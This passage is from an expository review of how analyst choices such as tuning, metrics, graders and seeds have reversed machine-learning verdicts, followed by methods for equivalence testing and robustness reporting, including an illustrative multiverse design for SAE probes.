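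The Bayesian model uses data from all five tasks, including two outside the core set, and allows for differences in skill between participants. Under this model, the probability that AI helped is 78 percent for the core tasks and 86 percent for a typical new one. The researchers chose the model after the trial, knowing that few people had finished. The other Bayesian models they tried gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks.

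Another model was based on how far each person got, to include partial progress. For each of four tasks, it gave a probability between 81 and 96 percent that people with AI tended to get further. That group was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, but this is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps.

The estimates therefore differ in direction but are similarly uncertain. All three intervals in the table include both a risk ratio of 1, meaning no effect, and a ratio of 2.

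## Reversed verdicts elsewhere in machine learning

A few analyst choices have changed published verdicts in other parts of machine learning too. Researchers have overturned or weakened conclusions about language models, image generators and training algorithms by tuning the competing methods more evenly, changing the metric, or finding faults in the task or the grader. Many of the interpretability verdicts changed for the same reasons.

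### Tuning the older method too

Before training a network, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate. People who invent a method tend to tune it much more thoroughly than they tune its rivals, which can make an older method look obsolete.

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, tested this on three designs for language models. The LSTM dates from 1997. The recurrent highway network and NAS, a design found by automated search, were new and had both beaten the LSTM in published results. The researchers gave all three the same number of trainable weights and the same automatic tuner. These are the scores on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text:

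| Design | Best earlier published perplexity at similar size | Perplexity after equal tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The LSTM went from last to first. Melis and colleagues estimated from repeated runs that a gap of 1.0 is reliable, and the LSTM led NAS by 1.4, only modestly more than that. The lead was larger on a second dataset, but on a third the LSTM and the highway network tied. They could not rule out that their setup favoured LSTMs, but thought it more likely that the highway network had less to gain because its inventors had already tuned it well.

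Thorough tuning takes a lot of computing power. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one of the LSTMs, and Melis and colleagues estimated that a simple grid search would need thousands to get within 3 points of the same score. The gap between the LSTM and NAS is smaller than 3 points, so a team with less computing power could easily have reversed their ranking.

In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from real ones. On each of four datasets, they tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each version, then retrained it 50 times with the best setting. Reproducing the experiments takes about 6.85 years of computing on a single graphics processor. They concluded that most versions reach similar scores with enough tuning, and found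 no evidence that any version consistently outperforms the original "non-saturating" GAN. A supposedly worse version could beat a better one if it was tuned more.

Their scores are less even than this conclusion suggests. The scores measure the distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. One later version, the Wasserstein GAN, had a lower average than the original on all four datasets. The difference was negligible on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8) but large on photographs of celebrities (41.3 against 55.0). The Wasserstein GAN was also more sensitive to its settings when the researchers carried them over from one dataset to another. The study is therefore weaker evidence that the algorithms are equally good than that tuning can outweigh the choice of algorithm.

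Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. Many papers in the field had reported improvements of more than 100 percent over the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) traced some of the low baseline scores to a 2016 paper whose code used only one pair for every two images in a training batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. Most later papers copied the low scores instead of running the baseline again.

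Musgrave and colleagues retrained 13 methods on three datasets with the same network. They tuned each method by cross-validation, without using the test images, and averaged ten runs. Accuracy had appeared to rise steeply from 2006 to 2019, but in these tests it was nearly flat. On bird photographs, the contrastive loss even had the highest accuracy, 68.1 percent, under one of the two ways of combining the trained networks. On cars, it scored 81.8 percent, against 85.5 for the best method.

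Tuning wasn't the only cause. Some papers had also given their own method a better starting network than its rivals, and most had used the test set to choose which version of a model to report. The common setup also put one newer method, FastAP, at a disadvantage. It did poorly with batches of 32 images but about as well as the others with batches of 256. Musgrave and colleagues still make a strong case against the claimed progress, because the old baseline improved so much when they implemented it properly. Stronger baselines similarly removed much of the apparent advantage of SAE probes.

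### A multiverse analysis of training algorithms

Bell and Kampman (2021) proposed in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* that machine-learning researchers adopt multiverse analysis and report results for all reasonable hyperparameters. Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) applied multiverse analysis to two disputes in *Modeling the Machine Learning Multiverse*.

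Hyperparameters such as the learning rate are continuous, so nobody can run every specification. Bell and colleagues trained networks at an initial set of hyperparameter settings, then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the results at all other settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. They chose new settings where another run would most reduce the total uncertainty, and repeated the process. Ordinary tuning concentrates on the settings that look best, but this method also explores settings where a technique fails.

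The first dispute, which Cooper and colleagues had also studied, was over whether Adam or an older training algorithm, SGD with momentum, performs better. Wilson and colleagues reported in 2017 that SGD did better, but its advantage on one image task disappeared when Cooper and colleagues, and another group, also tuned Adam's setting $\epsilon$. Bell and colleagues tested 96 combinations of learning rate and $\epsilon$ on the same task. SGD did better over a wide range of learning rates, but Adam did better below about 0.001. The learning rate alone explained about 99 percent of the variation in the performance difference between the algorithms, and $\epsilon$ explained almost none.

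This seems to contradict the earlier replications, but the studies asked different questions. The replications looked for any settings at which Adam catches up, while Bell and colleagues measured what matters on average across a chosen range. The range may also explain the disagreement. Adam moves the weights by

$$\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\hat m$ is an average of recent gradients, and $\hat v$ is an average of their squares. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\hat v}$, the denominator is nearly constant and Adam behaves like SGD with momentum. Bell and colleagues went no higher than $\epsilon=10^{-4}$, which may have been too low for this.

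Bell and colleagues also gave both algorithms the same learning rate in each specification, although someone choosing between them would tune it separately for each algorithm. Some of the specifications are therefore poor tests of which algorithm is better. Bell and colleagues suggest that the choice of algorithm may make little difference once the learning rate is suitable.

The second dispute was over whether networks do worse on new data when trained on larger batches. Bell and colleagues varied the batch size from 16 to 8,192, along with the learning rate, the network and the dataset. On two of the three datasets, accuracy held up as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size, and they found no consistent evidence that large batches in themselves reduced accuracy.

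The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak. Of 224 runs, 124 failed to train or did not fit the training data well enough for the analysis, and no network learned anything useful on the third dataset. The statistical test favoured an interaction between batch size and learning rate by a factor of only $1/0.58\approx1.7$, or about 2.9 without the third dataset.

The whole project took 1,138 hours of GPU time and cost about $775, so multiverse analysis can be affordable when each run is small. Bell and colleagues accept that the search space is a choice, but argue that choosing a range is more principled than choosing a single point, and that stating the range lets critics see what to extend.

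### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. A larger model might therefore acquire a dangerous ability without warning.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric creates most of these jumps. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability $p$, independently, and the answer has $L$ tokens. A metric that requires the whole answer to be correct gives an accuracy of about

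$$p^L.$$

For $L=5$, if $p$ rises in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy goes from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. The expected number of wrong tokens falls evenly, from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5, so the improvement looks sudden only when measured by accuracy.

Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' answers to arithmetic problems by the number of tokens that needed correcting, and the jumps in performance became gradual improvements. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on the original metric. The researchers also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all-or-nothing credit for multiple-choice answers. That share alone could mean that most tasks use those metrics. But when they rescored another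 family of models, LaMDA, with a metric that also counts the probability given to the right option, its emergent abilities disappeared.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, dispute several steps. They say that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, because answering 2724 instead of 9724 needs only one correction but is off by 7,000. This is a good objection to using the metric to judge arithmetic skill, but it matters less for the narrower claim that the models' outputs changed gradually.

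They also criticise one of the rules for identifying emergence, which divides the range of scores by the typical difference in score between successive models and requires a result above 100. Four successive models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent would get only 8.5, despite the obvious jump. The rule is strict, but Schaeffer and colleagues also used another group's hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, and those abilities also appeared under only four of 39 metrics.

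The better objections come from jumps that remain when the metric changes. Berti and colleagues point out that Wei and colleagues had already found such jumps on a few tasks, including one on the periodic table. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks during training. Performance began to improve sharply once the training loss fell below a certain level, whether the researchers measured accuracy or the probability of the right answer. This is evidence of a threshold in training loss, though not necessarily in model size, which the original definition concerned.

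Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggest that both sides of the debate over emergent capabilities had missed the role of random seeds. They trained hundreds of small networks of each size on tasks such as addition. Near the size at which the ability to do a task appeared, the runs split into a group that had learned it and a group that hadn't. A researcher who trained one network per size could see a jump or a steady rise, depending on the seed, even though the probability of learning the task changed gradually with size.

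The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy. They found the same split in 80 copies of a language model with half a billion parameters, after randomising its last layers and training it further. However, the failing copies had mostly not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, so the result provides little evidence about sudden gains in knowledge or reasoning.

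Schaeffer and colleagues' result is therefore a partial reversal. The choice of metric explains many of the reported jumps, but the general claim that emergence is a mirage was too strong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reaches a similar conclusion.

### Unsolvable puzzles and very long answers

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that models trained to reason at length fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. They used four puzzles whose difficulty they could control, and took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of $n$ disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, which takes at least $2^n-1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be together. Accuracy fell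 to zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle, and near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of their token budget left.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, made several objections within days. The best is that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, as it did in the study's larger puzzles. The models' zero scores on those unsolvable puzzles should not count, but the objection does not affect smaller River Crossing puzzles or the other three games.

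The objection about output limits is weaker. At about 10 tokens per move, a full answer for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens, and one for 13 disks takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. But Lawsen concedes that most models failed before reaching nine disks, which would need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen then argues that models chose to stop early, but quotes only one output that mentions stopping to avoid making the answer too long, which can't show how often this happened.

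Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy. There were too few trials for a reliable estimate, and writing a program is a different task from carrying out the moves. The standard solution is a few lines long and appears in many textbooks, so a model can know it without being able to make thousands of moves correctly.

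The study counted an answer as correct only if the whole sequence of moves worked, so a small, constant error rate would produce a collapse by the same arithmetic that produces sudden abilities. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time would solve 8 disks (255 moves) about 77 percent of the time, 10 disks about 36 percent, and 12 disks less than 2 percent. Lawsen gives a similar calculation for tokens but rejects it as an account of what models can do, because it assumes that they can't notice and adapt to their own limits. A constant error rate also cannot explain why models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles. But because it can produce a steep fall in accuracy, such a fall is weak evidence that a model's reasoning breaks down at a particular puzzle size.

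The replies leave largely intact the narrow result that these models, given these prompts, often failed to write out long solutions. But they seriously weaken the broader conclusion that Shojaee and colleagues drew from early 2025 models, that there is a fundamental limit on reasoning. Later progress weakens it further. In July 2025, experimental reasoning models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from the year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. Those results are hard to reconcile with a low ceiling on what reasoning models can do, although they don't retest the models on the original puzzles.

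### Faulty tests and adapted setups

A grader can also reject correct work. In the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, models try to fix problems in real software, and tests grade their changes. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value, both because models had seen some of the problems in training and because many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

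These faults push scores in opposite directions, and they don't simply cancel out. On a hypothetical benchmark where a tenth of the tests accept only the original programmers' solution, a model that solved every problem in its own way would score 90 percent, while one that had memorised the original solutions could score 100. Differences near the top of the scale would then reflect memorisation more than skill.

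The setup around a model, including its instructions and tools, can matter as much as the grader. If model A scores 70 percent on a reasoning test and model B scores 80 percent, both with the standard setup, model B ranks higher. If model A scores 100 percent with a setup adapted for it, the ranking reverses.

The 100 percent score is the relevant one for judging whether model A can solve the problems at all. The standard scores are better for comparing the models, and they put model B ahead. Comparing A's 100 percent with B's 80 percent would reverse the ranking because only A's score comes from an adapted setup.

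### Why these cases give no rate of reversal

The kinds of choices that can overturn verdicts in interpretability can evidently overturn them elsewhere in machine learning too. These cases can't show whether interpretability's verdicts change more often than those in other areas, because this section includes only cases where a verdict changed.

Publication makes the problem worse. Bell and Kampman describe a bias towards positive results in machine learning, as in psychology. For someone rechecking a famous claim, a reversal is the exciting result, and a confirmation may seem too dull to write up. If a fraction $r$ of all rechecks reverse the original verdict, and researchers publish a share $a$ of the reversals and a share $b$ of the confirmations, then the fraction of reversals among published rechecks is

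$$\frac{ra}{ra+(1-r)b}.$$

Suppose 10 percent of rechecks reverse the verdict, and researchers publish 80 percent of the reversals but only 10 percent of the confirmations. Reversals would make up about 47 percent of the published rechecks ($0.08/0.17$). Researchers also tend to recheck claims they already doubt, so even a complete record of rechecks could make the average verdict look more fragile than it is.

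A critic can also produce a reversal by luck. Someone who tries 20 changes to a published experiment and reports the one that overturns it makes the same mistake as the invented group that reported the best of 20 SAE probes. Studies that rerun a whole set of methods under one procedure, like those on metric learning and GANs, are less vulnerable because they report the results for every method, but the researchers may still have picked a field whose progress looked suspicious.

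Estimating how often verdicts are reversed would require rechecking a random sample of published verdicts, like the one Aczel and colleagues drew from the social sciences, and reporting every result. Registered reports, which Bell and Kampman recommend, would help. In this format, a journal accepts a study based on its question and methods before anyone runs the experiments. Bell and Kampman also suggest that teams repeat important findings without the original code, to test whether the conclusions hold when someone else makes the choices.

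## How to report a conclusion so that others can see what it survives

In the disputes over saliency maps, SAE probes and steering, somebody had to rerun the experiments to find out what the conclusions depended on. The original researchers can save their critics much of this work, and most of the steps take little effort.

### Before the first run

A claim should name the method, the use, the models and the baselines. An experiment could support "On Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe on up to 128 SAE latents detects labelled properties no better than a linear probe on the raw activations", but no experiment can support "SAEs are useless". With the specific claim, readers who want SAEs for exploring a dataset can see that it doesn't cover their use, and readers with a better SAE know which baseline they have to beat.

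The researchers should then list their choices, and the options for each, before they see any results. Mahale's protocol for circuits requires a citation for every option. This makes it harder to invent weak variants that make a method look fragile, but a citation shows only that somebody has used an option, not that it was a good one. *Chapter 5 Checking for Robustness*, from BITSS, a Berkeley initiative for research transparency, adds three conditions. An alternative analysis should be a sensible test of the question, be statistically valid, and not duplicate another one on the list. The second condition would exclude any probe whose settings were chosen using the test data, even if many papers have done this.

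Mahale also took the easy precaution of drafting two abstracts before the main run, one for each possible outcome, so that neither could later be presented as a surprise. Mahale logged every departure from the plan and noted whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result.

The method and the baseline should get the same tuning budget, which can be measured in configurations or computing time. Trying twenty configurations of each is fair if they take about the same time to run, but training one SAE can take more computing time than fitting thousands of linear probes. A paper should therefore report both the number of configurations and the computing time for each. It also helps to show the best validation score after, say, 5, 10 and 20 configurations. If the baseline is still improving at the end, it probably needed more tuning.

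Researchers should make all these choices on validation data and use the test data only once. When validation scores are unreliable, fixing one configuration in advance is safer.

After the analysis, researchers should report how many specifications gave each conclusion, which decision changes the conclusion most often, and the worst case. For a negative claim, the worst case is the specification in which the method did best. Researchers should test that specification again on new data.

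### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

Suppose SAE probes and ordinary probes get nearly the same score. To test whether the two are equally good for practical purposes, researchers must first choose $\delta$, the smallest effect worth caring about. The minimum reliable difference is a different quantity, because it depends on the noise in a test rather than on what anyone needs.

Equivalence tests come from pharmacology, where companies use them to show that the body absorbs a generic drug much as it absorbs the original. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests. One tries to reject the hypothesis that the true difference is $-\delta$ or lower, and the other that it is $+\delta$ or higher. If both succeed at the 5 percent level, the researchers can declare the methods equivalent within that margin. This happens exactly when the 90 percent confidence interval for the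 difference lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$. With $n$ runs of each method, an observed difference $\hat\Delta$ and a standard deviation $s$ between runs, the interval is

$$\hat\Delta \pm t\,s\sqrt{2/n},$$

where $t$ is the 95th percentile of a $t$ distribution with $2(n-1)$ degrees of freedom.

Take an invented case with a margin of 0.01 AUC. A group runs each kind of probe eight times, drawing new training examples every time. The SAE probes average 0.925 and the ordinary probes 0.930, and the standard deviation between runs is 0.004. The standard error is $0.004\sqrt{2/8}=0.002$, and $t$ is 1.76, so the interval is

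$$-0.005\pm0.0035,$$

or from −0.0085 to −0.0015. It fits inside ±0.01, so the probes are equivalent by this standard. But the interval also excludes zero, and an ordinary significance test would find that the SAE probes are worse ($p\approx0.03$). Both conclusions are correct. The SAE probes are slightly worse, and the difference is too small to matter.

If the group had run each probe only twice and got the same averages and standard deviation, the interval would have been about −0.017 to 0.007, which would have shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

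Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe a real case of this kind. An earlier study by Knopov had compared two ways of training an image model, with two runs of each. The AUCs differed by less than 0.006, yet the equivalence test with a margin of 0.01 gave $p=0.33$. In a simulation with the same variation between runs, two runs of each method demonstrated equivalence only about 3 percent of the time. For an 80 percent chance of demonstrating it when the methods really are equal, the number of runs per method must be at least

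$$n\ge\frac{2s^2(1.645+1.282)^2}{\delta^2}.$$

With $s=0.008$ and $\delta=0.01$, this gives 11, and a correction for small samples raises it to 12. Halving the margin would roughly quadruple the number. The estimate of 12 is very rough, with a 95 percent interval from 4 to 3,542, because two runs per method are too few to estimate the variation between runs precisely.

Adding test questions can't replace these runs. When Knopov and Shvai simulated large variation between runs, 95 percent intervals that resampled only the test images contained the true difference about 53 percent of the time, however many runs they used. Many interpretability papers could easily make the same mistake by resampling prompts while using only one trained SAE.

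The margin should depend on the consequences of being wrong. Knopov and Shvai used 0.01 because a smaller gain wouldn't justify the extra work of adopting the new training method. The same margin would be much too wide for the harmful-request detector with an AUC of 0.999. That detector misranks one in 1,000 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and a drop of 0.01 in AUC would raise that to 11 in 1,000.

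Researchers who are unsure which margin to use can try several. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 percentage points to compare eight high-scoring models, then repeated the tests with 3 and 7. In interpretability, *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) tested whether small neural-network probes and linear probes were equivalent across ten models, using a margin of twice the tolerance for near-ties among the best layers. That rule is clear, but it is based on how the scores behaved rather than how the probes would be used, so a reader might reasonably want a different margin.

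Choosing the margin after seeing the data makes the test meaningless, since some margin will always be wide enough to pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) addresses this by reporting, for each null result, the narrowest margin that would have passed. It calls this margin an exclusion bound, meaning that the data rule out effects at least that large. If the bound is wider than any sensible margin, the result is inconclusive.

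"SAE probes add nothing" is a one-sided claim, because an SAE probe that does much worse than the baseline also adds nothing. So only the upper end of the interval has to stay below the margin.

### Existing proposals and their loopholes

Several groups have proposed standard ways to report robustness. Most of these methods apply within a single study, but Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the Journal of Robustness Reports*, set up a journal for short reanalyses by other people.

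| Proposal | What readers get | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Mahale's filability rule | Modal share, flip rate and number of discarded specifications | 1,320 circuit searches in the GPT-2 study |
| Stability Check and checklist of van der Ben and colleagues | Agreement between scores when one part of the evaluation changes | One more scoring run per condition |
| Young's sensitivity range | Lowest and highest result across graders | $48.99 for Claude Sonnet 4 to grade 10,276 cases |
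| Conclusion-survival analysis in *When AI Analysts Disagree* | Share of specifications that support the published result | $28 to $96 and two to five hours of agents' time per paper |
| Robustness reports, as Bartoš and colleagues describe them | At least two independent reanalyses of up to 500 words each | No fees, but the time of at least two teams |

Mahale's rule is for companies that want to file a circuit as evidence of how their system works. A claim is filable at tolerance $\alpha$ if its modal share $\pi^*$ satisfies

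$$\pi^*\ge1-\alpha.$$

Mahale tested tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 percent, which require modal shares of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The GPT-2 circuits reached 0.411. The rule is attractive because a regulator can apply it without deciding which analyst choices are correct. But at the loosest tolerance, with a modal share of 0.80, two randomly chosen specifications still give different claims 32 to 36 percent of the time, depending on how the other conclusions divide. Even at 0.95, they differ almost 10 percent of the time.

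A company could pass more easily by making its claim vaguer. When Mahale's statements had only two possible conclusions, the modal share rose to 0.729, and a claim as vague as "something in this model produces the behaviour" would score 1. The company also draws up the list of specifications, so it could leave out unfavourable ones. Counting failed searches lowers the share, and the most common claim came from less than 20 percent of all the specifications that Mahale ran. Mahale's protocol does require companies to report the discards. A regulator could close more of the loopholes by writing the list of specifications and the possible claims itself.

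In the Stability Check, researchers repeat an evaluation of autointerpretability scores with one thing changed, by default the random sample of examples. The scores pass if the intraclass correlation is at least 0.5 and the lists of top-scoring latents overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. The second threshold is very low. With 250 latents, two random top-ten lists share 0.4 latents on average, so an overlap of about 0.8 latents would meet it.

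Van der Ben and colleagues' checklist asks for the text collection, the sampling method, the number of random samples, the model that wrote the descriptions, and at least one measure of stability. A team that wanted its scores to look reliable could vary only the wording of the descriptions. For simulation scores on Apertus 8B, varying the wording gave an intraclass correlation of 0.93, while changing the sample gave −0.05. Adding latents that are sure to score badly would also raise the correlation, because it goes up when latents differ more from one another, even if each latent's score is as noisy as before. Van der Ben and colleagues say that passing is a minimum condition and does not show that the scores are valid.

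Young recommends reporting a range, for example that faithfulness is "69.7%–82.6% depending on classifier stringency", and publishing the graders' full prompts. This is probably the easiest of the proposals to adopt, since even the most expensive grader costs about half a cent per case. However, two nearly identical graders would produce a misleadingly narrow range, and adding graders can widen the range but never narrow it, so a thorough researcher may look less certain than a careless one. An overall range can also hide much larger disagreements, like the one over sycophancy hints. If a paper needs one headline figure, it can follow *Lie to Me*, where Young used Sonnet's rates as the main result for comparability and caution, and reported the other grader's rates alongside them.

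In a conclusion-survival analysis, AI agents run a multiverse analysis of a published result. A specification supports the result if it gives an effect in the same direction with $p<0.05$. The analysis also measures how much the survival rate, the share of specifications that support the result, depends on each choice. In one paper, 58 percent of specifications supported the result when they used the published definition of the outcome, and 2 percent did when they used an alternative.

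A second company's model repeated the whole analysis on the same ten papers and reached the same overall verdict on six. On another paper, it found 46 percent survival instead of 10 percent because it never proposed an important control. Authors could therefore try several models and publish the most favorable analysis. *When AI Analysts Disagree* recommends combining several models' proposals, which would make such selective reporting harder.

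A high survival rate can also be misleading. In one of the ten papers, 91 of 192 specifications supported the conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the action that was supposed to cause it. A random network could serve as a similar control for a claim that an SAE has found what a model learned.

The survival rule needs to change for negative results. A specification should support a negative result only if its interval rules out effects larger than the margin. If $p$ above 0.05 were enough, researchers could make a negative result survive every specification by using a tiny test set.

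The reanalyses in the *Journal of Robustness Reports* come from people with less reason to protect the original result. The idea came from the same group's *Introducing synchronous robustness reports* (2025), which proposed publishing such reports alongside the original paper. Bartoš and colleagues offer the reports as a substitute for many-analysts studies, which need more resources. Each report may have one table or figure, and its authors must share their code and data. The journal ignores the outcome when deciding what to accept, which should reduce the bias towards publishing reversals.

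Editors invite submissions to ensure that the analyses differ from one another, so the range of analyses depends heavily on whom they invite. A reanalyst could also run many analyses and submit only the most surprising one, and 500 words leave little room to describe such a search. The format is still fairly untested. SciPost's *About Journal of Robustness Reports* lists three publications for 2025. Two early reports reanalysed a taste test of Belgian mineral water against Amsterdam tap water. Zloteanu (2026), in *What robustness is Robustness Reports reporting?*, strongly supports the idea but was more uncertain after reading three papers than before.

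Reanalyses can be fragile too. Auspurg and Brüderl challenged the finding that researchers' views on immigration predicted their results, and said that correcting a coding error removed its statistical significance. Breznau and Borjas dispute this in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, arguing that the challenge is itself not robust.

### An illustrative multiverse for SAE probes

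The following design is an illustration, and nobody seems to have run it. It tests the claim that SAE probes add nothing to ordinary probes on one model, Gemma 2 9B. The result of each specification is the SAE probe's AUC minus the ordinary probe's, averaged over the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected. The margin is 0.01.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | About 25, 50, 75 and 90 percent of the way through the model | 4 |
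| Token pooling | Last token; all tokens, with the maximum of each latent; all tokens, with the sum | 3 |
| SAE type | Standard, BatchTopK or Matryoshka | 3 |
| Number of latents | 16, 128 or the whole dictionary | 3 |
| Baseline set | One linear probe, or the best of five kinds of probe on validation data | 2 |
| Data regime | Plentiful, scarce, mislabelled or unfamiliar | 4 |

Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries of several sizes. Van der Ben and colleagues compared the same three types. The options for pooling and latents come from the studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and Gallifant and colleagues. Whenever the SAE probe can use all the tokens, the ordinary probe can also use them, with attention pooling.

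Multiplying the options gives $4\times3\times3\times3\times2\times4=864$ specifications. Validation scores can't reliably pick the best of five baselines when the data are mislabelled or unfamiliar, so the single linear probe is the only valid baseline in those cases. That removes 216 specifications. The remaining 648 need only 12 SAEs, one of each type at each layer, because the other choices affect the probes and not the SAEs.

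The data regimes are different questions more than interchangeable options, so the paper should give separate counts for each regime.

A cheaper version runs a third of the specifications. Pooling, SAE type and number of latents can combine in 27 ways, and the group can run nine of them at each layer:

| | 16 latents | 128 latents | Whole dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Standard | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
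| Maximum | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | Standard |
| Sum | Matryoshka | Standard | BatchTopK |

Each SAE type appears once in every row and column, so it is paired with every kind of pooling and every number of latents. At the next layer, the group replaces Standard with BatchTopK, BatchTopK with Matryoshka, and Matryoshka with Standard. After three layers, it has tried all 27 combinations. This leaves 216 specifications, within the range of 100 to 250 that *When AI Analysts Disagree* used for each set of analyses. The group needs fewer probes but still needs all 12 SAEs.

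If a combination works at only one layer, this sample has a two-thirds chance of missing it. The group also can't fully determine from it which decision matters most, because no two specifications at the same layer differ only in pooling, only in SAE type or only in the number of latents. The group can address this by running the remaining 18 combinations at the layer where SAE probes did best. That adds 108 specifications, bringing the total to 324, half the full design. The counts in the paper should still come from the original 216, because the additions overrepresent the SAEs' best layer.

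Each specification then gets one of three verdicts. It rules out a useful gain if the upper end of its 90 percent interval is below 0.01, shows a useful gain if the whole interval is above 0.01, and is unresolved otherwise.

Suppose first that all 216 specifications rule out a useful gain. The paper could print:

> In all 216 specifications on Gemma 2 9B, we ruled out an average gain of 0.01 AUC or more from SAE probes. The most favourable interval ended at 0.007.

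Running more specifications doesn't make this claim easier to support, because a single failure would refute it.

In another possible outcome, SAE probes help only in a particular setup:

> SAE probes gained more than 0.01 AUC in 20 of the 24 specifications where we summed the whole dictionary over all tokens, and again on new data. We ruled out such a gain in the other 196 specifications.

The modal share here is $196/216\approx0.91$, so "SAE probes add nothing" would pass Mahale's rule at a 10 percent tolerance. A practitioner who saw only that conclusion would miss the one setup worth using.

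The data may also be too noisy to decide:

> We can't tell whether SAE probes help. In 130 of 216 specifications, the data were compatible with both no gain and a gain of more than 0.01 AUC. We estimate that we would need four times as many runs to find out.

That paper shouldn't be called "SAE Probes Add Nothing", even if the average gain was close to zero in every specification.
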